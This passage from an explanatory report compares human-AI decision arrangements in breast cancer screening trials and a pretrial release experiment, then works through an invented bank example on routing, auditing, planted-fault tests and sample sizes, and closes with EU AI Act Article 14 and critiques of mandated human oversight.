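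*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a more hopeful interpretation, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and raise more concern about overdiagnosis. The trial compared two complete screening arrangements, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the highlighted areas.

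### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist has decided

A much larger German study, PRAIM, gave radiologists their AI warning later. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either found something suspicious, a consensus conference with a senior radiologist decided whether to recall the woman. This is an either-objects rule with an extra step to remove false alarms.

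The AI system tagged more than half of the examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first read these without a warning, and an alert appeared only if the radiologist judged them unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

| Safety net in the AI-supported group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 |
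| Rated highly suspicious by the AI | 3,959 |
| Alert shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Only about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, but radiologists accepted nearly half of them. Radiologists received only about 20 alerts each over 20 months, so there was probably little alert fatigue. The alerts were also informative, since 38% of women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 15% of all recalled women in the study.

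Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, although the other reader might have caught some of them. The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. At publication nobody knew how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, because counting interval cancers takes two to three years of follow-up.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a bigger concern here than in MASAI.

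PRAIM is also weaker evidence than MASAI because it wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it for the images it tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers adjusted for the radiologists and the AI's tag, and several other methods gave similar results. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

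The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept the human and machine readings fully separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI read every examination alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its result, and could send a case to the consensus conference on its own. This arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists did. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI also found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. A machine reader can evidently replace one of two human readers without an overall loss of accuracy, at least when neither influences the other.

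### Wrong scores still mislead radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and the least experienced were affected most. Because the researchers planted the errors, the study does not measure how often a real screening system makes wrong suggestions.

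PRAIM contains a possible sign of the same problem in practice. Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations with AI support (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (2.3 per 10,000). Radiologists would produce this pattern if they trusted the "normal" tag and looked less carefully. They read these images in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for images with neither a tag nor an alert. But the gap in cancers found could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose which images to read with AI. Some radiologists in the comparison group had also seen the tag in their list of cases.

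Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in the normal-tagged examinations would have been missed, but finding them took 1,905 recalls, or about 95 for each cancer. The calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so it doesn't show that leaving these examinations unread would be safe.

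### Risk recommendations for a judge

The pretrial release experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history and current charges to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

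The researchers, including Kosuke Imai of Harvard, randomly varied whether the judge received the PSA in each case. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, using interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases. The table gives the counts from the paper's 2024 version.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
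|---|---|---|
| Both favour release | 510 | 543 |
| Both favour cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge releases, algorithm favours cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge sets cash bail, algorithm favours release | 89 | 70 |

The judge disagreed with the algorithm in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 24% after seeing it, so the recommendation had some influence. But the share of people given cash bail hardly changed (25.2% and 25.6%), and the judge's error rate didn't change significantly. An error here means releasing someone who is then rearrested, or setting cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested after release on a signature bond.

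The algorithm alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. When this error and releases followed by a rearrest were counted together, the difference between the algorithm and the judge was clear only among non-white arrestees. Across all arrestees, the data favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by a rearrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

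Llama 3, an older language model given the same inputs as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge. This is only weak evidence about newer models or about a model with access to the whole case file.

The researchers also looked for cases in which the recommendation would help the judge, and found them only where the risk scores were fairly high and the algorithm had flagged a risk of violence. Showing the recommendation in those cases alone would have lowered the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

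### Outcomes that nobody can observe

When the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It prevents them from counting how many people received cash bail unnecessarily, but a randomised trial can still show whether that number rises or falls.

Suppose the judge handles two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 people, one without the recommendation and one with it. An unknown number of people in each group, N, would stay out of trouble if released. Randomisation makes N about the same in both. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 600 of these people. With it, the judge releases 580. Unnecessary cash bail therefore rises from N − 600 to N − 580, an increase of 20 whatever N is:

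change in unnecessary cash bail = correct releases without the recommendation − correct releases with it

This works only if the recommendation affects the arrested person through the judge's decision alone. If a judge told people their risk scores, for example, that might change their behaviour regardless of the decision.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for that comparison. Such a range can still be useful, as in the cases the judge decided without the PSA. In those cases, the algorithm would have set cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and the court could see whether they were rearrested. It would have released 89 people for whom the judge set cash bail, and how they would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. Even if cash bail was unnecessary for all 89, the algorithm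 would have set more unnecessary cash bail than the judge unless at least 106 of the 195 were rearrested. That would be 54%, compared with a rearrest rate of 25% in the whole sample.

Defining a correct decision is also difficult. The analysis treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would be rearrested after release on a signature bond, even if cash bail wouldn't prevent the rearrest. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose distinguishing between people whose rearrest cash bail would prevent and people who would be rearrested either way. They also allow for people who would be rearrested only if the judge set cash bail. No court can observe which group a person belongs to, because each person receives only one decision.

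Imai and colleagues' data come from a similar trial in Utah, where the judges were harsher than the algorithm. Judges there disagreed with it in about 58% of cases when they didn't see its recommendation and 52% when they did. Seeing it also raised the share of people released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%. In both places, the recommendation increased judges' agreement with the algorithm by about six percentage points, but that doesn't show that their decisions improved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the wider research in *Man and Machine*, conclude that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

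### Why the results might differ

Breast screening and pretrial release differ in several ways that could explain why machines helped more in one than in the other. The trials compared arrangements within each field, but none varied these conditions to see which ones matter.

| Condition | Breast screening | Pretrial release | Is it tested as an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later ground truth | Biopsies, and diagnoses in the years after a clear result | Behaviour after the decision the judge actually made | No |
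| Stable cases | Recalling a woman doesn't change whether she has cancer | Cash bail may change whether a person is rearrested | No |
| Narrow question | Does this image need further investigation? | Is the risk high enough to justify the costs of cash bail? | No |
| Independent second readings | Standard practice, and kept in PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD | One judge, who sees the recommendation before deciding | Partly |
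| Measured workload | 44% less reading in MASAI | The judge still decides every case | The saving is tested, but not its effect on accuracy |

Follow-up results probably help breast screening because developers can train a system on mammograms of confirmed cancers and of women who were still healthy at a later screening, as Vara did, and researchers can identify cancers that both the radiologists and the system missed. The results are still incomplete, however, because nobody can tell which of the detected cancers would never have caused harm.

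The narrow question may matter because it leaves less room for disagreement about values. A judge who rejects a recommendation of cash bail may accept the algorithm's risk estimate but think the risk is too low to justify the harm bail would do to the defendant. Better predictions wouldn't resolve that disagreement. The 1.78 threshold shows that the weight given to each type of error affects which decision-maker looks better, but it doesn't show that judges disagreed with the algorithm because they weighed the errors differently.

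Independence between readers is the explanation with the most direct support, since ScreenTrustCAD tested a machine reader whose results the radiologists couldn't see. But it can't be the whole explanation, because most examinations in MASAI had only one human reader, who could see the AI's marks, and the results were at least roughly as good as with two independent radiologists. PRAIM's late alert may protect radiologists from automation bias, as Eisemann and colleagues believe, but the study didn't compare it with an alert shown at the start.

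The quality of the machine may matter more than any condition in the table. *ESR Essentials* reports that AI alone generally detects more cancers on mammograms than radiologists do, with slightly more false alarms. In comparisons with radiologists' past readings from real screening, AI and radiologists performed about equally well. The PSA recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Researchers have measured this difference in quality, but they haven't shown that it caused the difference in the hybrid systems' results.

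The AI's marks may also be more useful than the PSA's scores because a radiologist can re-examine the marked area. The PSA summarises a person's record, much of which the judge may already know, and doesn't point to anything new to examine. This explanation fits the earlier findings on overlapping information and on evidence that people can check, but neither trial tested it.

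## Designing and testing an arrangement: a worked example

An invented bank uses an AI system to decide 10,000 loan applications a week. A second AI system, the machine reviewer, checks whether each decision follows the bank's lending rules, and its verdict is right 90% of the time. The bank's clerks can read 1,000 decisions a week. Either the machine's verdict or a clerk's settles each case, so if that verdict is wrong, the outcome is wrong. Senior staff can find the right verdict by checking the full file, which takes longer. The figures are invented, but the accuracy rates roughly resemble those in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

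### Dividing the clerks' time

The machine is right on 60% of the 1,000 decisions where its confidence is lowest, and clerks are right on 75% of them. Sending those decisions to clerks takes up all their time.

| | Least confident 1,000 | Other 9,000 | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with the machine alone | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Errors with routing | 250 | 600 | 850 |

Routing removes 150 of the 1,000 errors and raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. The other 9,000 decisions, which nobody reads, still contain 600 errors, or one for every 15 decisions.

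The bank could move 200 of the 1,000 readings to a random audit of these confident cases. The sample would contain about 13 errors (200 × 600 ÷ 9,000). Clerks correct an average of 0.15 errors per low-confidence decision they read, so the bank would lose about 30 corrections. That estimate assumes all low-confidence readings are equally valuable, but the bank would stop sending clerks the decisions closest to the cut-off, where the clerks' advantage is probably smallest, so it might lose fewer than 30.

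Even if the bank corrected all 13 errors found by the audit, it would correct 17 fewer errors a week than before. But it would learn roughly how many confident errors the machine makes. One week's sample would put the number between 300 and 900 a week, and ten weeks' samples would narrow the range to between 500 and 700. If a new version of the machine doubled the number of confident errors, the next audit would probably find about 27 instead of 13.

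An audit can also show where the confident errors are. Suppose 200 of the 600 confident errors involve applicants paid in a foreign currency, who account for 400 of the 9,000 confident decisions. The machine is right on half of those 400, while clerks who know about the problem are right on 80%. Having these clerks read the cases corrects an average of 0.3 errors per case, twice as many as reading low-confidence cases.

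| How clerks use 1,000 readings | Errors corrected, not counting the audit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 low-confidence | 150 |
| 800 low-confidence, 200 audit | 120 |
| 400 low-confidence, 400 foreign-currency, 200 audit | 180 |

Once the bank finds the pattern, it can correct more errors than it did before the audit and still keep the audit going. If the confident errors follow no pattern, the bank will have only the estimate of how common they are.

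The bank shouldn't automatically replace the machine's verdict whenever an auditing clerk disagrees. Suppose clerks are right on 85% of confident cases, whether or not the machine is right. In a sample of 200, they would disagree with about 11 of the machine's 13 errors, but also with about 28 of its 187 right verdicts, so following them would introduce more errors than it corrected. Senior staff therefore need to check the 39 disagreements before anyone changes a decision.

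The disagreement rate is also nearly 20%, three times the machine's true error rate on these cases. If the bank knows how often clerks disagree with wrong verdicts (h) and with right ones (f), it can correct for this:

true error rate = (disagreement rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

Here that gives (19.7% − 15%) ÷ (85% − 15%), or 6.7%. But with only one week's sample, this method could easily be off by 8 percentage points, so the senior staff's checks are worth doing.

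### When some errors cost more than others

The 150 errors that routing removes are a fair measure of its benefit only if a missed fault and a false alarm are equally serious. For the bank, a missed fault might be a loan that the applicant can't afford, and a false alarm might delay a sound loan by a few days. Suppose the errors on the 1,000 low-confidence decisions divide as follows.

| | Missed faults | False alarms | Total |
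|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Clerks | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The clerks make fewer errors than the machine overall but miss 50 more faults. If a missed fault is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the machine and the clerks do equal harm (700 units each). If it is more than four times as harmful, routing these decisions to clerks increases the harm, even though accuracy rises. The bank could instead let either reviewer raise an alarm, after checking how many faults both miss.

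The audit can also be worthwhile when the errors have no pattern, if high-confidence errors are more harmful than low-confidence ones. The bank gives up 30 corrections to find 13 errors. If senior staff correct all 13, the audit immediately prevents at least as much harm as it allows when a high-confidence error is at least 2.25 times as harmful as a low-confidence one. High-confidence errors might be that harmful if, for example, the machine is most confident about large loans to established customers.

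### Testing both reviewers on the same cases

The bank can't draw up this budget until it has measured how accurate both reviewers are. It could start with a random sample of 300 low-confidence decisions and 1,500 confident ones. The confident sample needs to be larger because even 1,500 decisions would contain only about 100 machine errors. Clerks would judge all 1,800 decisions at the pace live use would require, without seeing the machine's verdicts. Senior staff would then establish the right verdicts without seeing either reviewer's answer.

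Next, the bank fills in the joint table. Scaled up to 1,000 low-confidence decisions, it might look like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | 500 | 250 |
| Clerk wrong | 100 | 150 |

Sending all these decisions to clerks corrects 250 errors and introduces 100, but leaves the 150 that both get wrong.

The third test repeats the readings with whatever machine assistance the bank plans to offer. Different clerks should read the same cases, because someone who has already judged a case may remember it. Suppose the bank shows them the machine's verdict.

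| Right answers by clerks | Unaided | With the machine's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machine is right (600) | 500 | 570 |
| Where the machine is wrong (400) | 250 | 180 |
| All 1,000 | 750 | 750 |

As in Shi and colleagues' study, two opposite changes offset each other in the total. Clerks now correct 70 fewer of the machine's errors and introduce 70 fewer of their own, which is a worse result if the machine's errors are more harmful. The bank can repeat this test with other kinds of assistance, such as quotations from the applicant's file.

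### Planting known faults

Once the arrangement is running, the bank needs to know whether clerks still catch faults. Airports face the same problem because bombs and guns are extremely rare in passengers' bags. Many use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a prohibited item into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image, so that the test doesn't hide a real threat.

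Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to insert an artificial item into 2.9% of bags. It also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more artificial items were also more likely to find the real ones, with odds about 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation in their score on artificial items.

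Screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the artificial ones, some of which looked unrealistic. If a bank plants faults in loan decisions, the results will therefore probably overstate how many real faults its clerks catch, but the bank can still use the results to compare clerks or follow changes over time.

A few planted faults are also a poor measure of an individual's performance. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 artificial items per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and this took 214 items on average. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, probably because screeners began to find nearly all the items,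 which made their scores too similar to distinguish good screeners from weak ones. The remedy is to replace the easiest items.

Suppose the bank has ten clerks who each read 100 decisions a week, and it plants a fault in 3% of those decisions. Each clerk receives three planted faults a week and needs about 33 weeks to receive 100, while the team receives 100 in less than four weeks. If the team catches 80 of those 100, the bank knows the team's detection rate on planted faults to within about 8 percentage points. The bank can therefore notice a decline in the team fairly quickly, but it would have to wait most of a year before judging individual clerks.

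The airport's data had no usable false-alarm rate, so Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners with high scores were better at spotting threats or just more inclined to flag bags. The bank can avoid this problem by including decisions that senior staff have already found to be sound. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no artificial item. The bank could hold back its feedback until the end of the day, though clerks might then learn less from it.

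The bank should also give the planted faults to the machine reviewer. Because of the routing, clerks would never see the faults that the machine confidently passes, so the bank can use these to learn which kinds of fault to look for in the audit.

### How many cases a fair comparison needs

The last test, for complementarity, compares the whole arrangement with the better single reviewer, which here is the machine at 90%. The bank should run this test on new cases, not the ones it used to choose the cut-off and the form of assistance.

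A gain of one percentage point is hard to detect. Suppose the bank randomly assigns some decisions to the machine alone, which has a true accuracy of 90%, and others to the hybrid arrangement, which has a true accuracy of 91%. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the bank would need about 13,500 decisions in each group.

The bank needs far fewer if it applies both arrangements to the same decisions. The approximate number is

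n = 7.85 × d ÷ g²

Here g is the gain and d is the share of decisions that one arrangement gets right and the other gets wrong. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the chosen chance of detecting the gain. At the bank, the joint table shows 350 such decisions in every 10,000, so d is 3.5%. Detecting a one-point gain requires 7.85 × 0.035 ÷ 0.01², or about 2,750 decisions.

The two arrangements can differ only on the 10% of decisions that go to clerks, so the bank has to establish the right answers only for those.

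| How the bank tests for a one-point gain | Decisions that need a right answer |
|---|---|
| Separate groups for each arrangement | 27,000 |
| Both arrangements on the same decisions | 2,750 |
| The same, but checking only low-confidence decisions | 275 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many cases. The calculation assumes that the results don't depend on a few unusually good or bad clerks, so the bank should spread the cases over as many clerks as it can. A test on 275 low-confidence decisions doesn't cover the 600 confident errors, so the bank still needs the audit for those. It also has to repeat the tests when it updates the machine.

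### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess credit, like the bank's. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

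The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This demands less than the bank's third test, because clerks could take a course on automation bias and still catch only 180 of the machine's 400 errors instead of 250. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider can warn about over-reliance and design the screen, but the bank decides how many cases each clerk must read, and only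 the bank can test its clerks on its own cases.

Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't expressly require a person to read every decision. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both would confirm 1% if their errors were unrelated, but 4.6% if their errors were correlated with a phi of 0.4. Beyond requiring separate checks, the article doesn't address this correlation.

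### A framework for assigning the work

Gaube and colleagues' framework is more detailed about who should do what. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the bank would have to consider how each kind of error affects applicants before it could count all errors equally.

The framework separates three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs, as the clerks do with low-confidence decisions. In systemic oversight, they look for problems across many cases and change the system, as the bank would after finding the foreign-currency errors. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. If the bank employed clerks only to correct individual decisions, nobody would be responsible for errors in the decisions that are never routed to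 them.

For each layer, Gaube and colleagues provide a template for specifying what information overseers receive, how they assess risk, when they should intervene and whether they have the authority to do so. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. These trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they didn't measure whether oversight became more accurate. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether oversight meets legal requirements is difficult, partly because the criteria are hard to make measurable.

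### Can required oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. They rely on people to perform checks that the available evidence suggests people mostly can't perform. They also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials and suppliers can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the algorithm or asking whether to use it.

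The second flaw could do harm even where oversight corrects some errors. Suppose the invented bank's earlier, slower process produced 700 errors a week. The new arrangement produces 850. The clerks remove 150 of the machine's errors, but if the regulator accepted the new system because they were there, their presence has left applicants worse off. A comparison with the better single reviewer wouldn't reveal this, so the bank should also compare the arrangement with the process it would replace.

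One reply is that the criticism applies only to poorly designed oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems, and responds by examining when oversight is effective. Gaube and colleagues draw on that work when they say that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. Baum and Laux (2026) add that people use "human in the loop" for roles with very different influence on the outcome, including a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Evidence that one of these roles fails doesn't show that the others do.

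Another reply is that critics and lawmakers both focus too much on one person facing one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and between them and its developers and the people it affects. At the bank, clerks who discuss odd cases with colleagues might notice the foreign-currency problem before the audit does, and rejected applicants who complain could reveal confident errors in applications that no clerk has read. Banks doesn't test this theory. Complaints would use none of the bank's 1,000 readings, but they would mostly reveal wrongful rejections, since few people complain about a loan they should not have received.

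These replies leave much of Green's criticism unanswered, because a law can require oversight without anyone showing that the conditions for it hold. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce experimental evidence that people can work with it as intended before they adopt it, and monitor the results afterwards. The bank's tests would supply most of that evidence, but they can't settle whether a bank should let an AI system decide loans at all, even if the arrangement makes fewer errors than the process it replaces.
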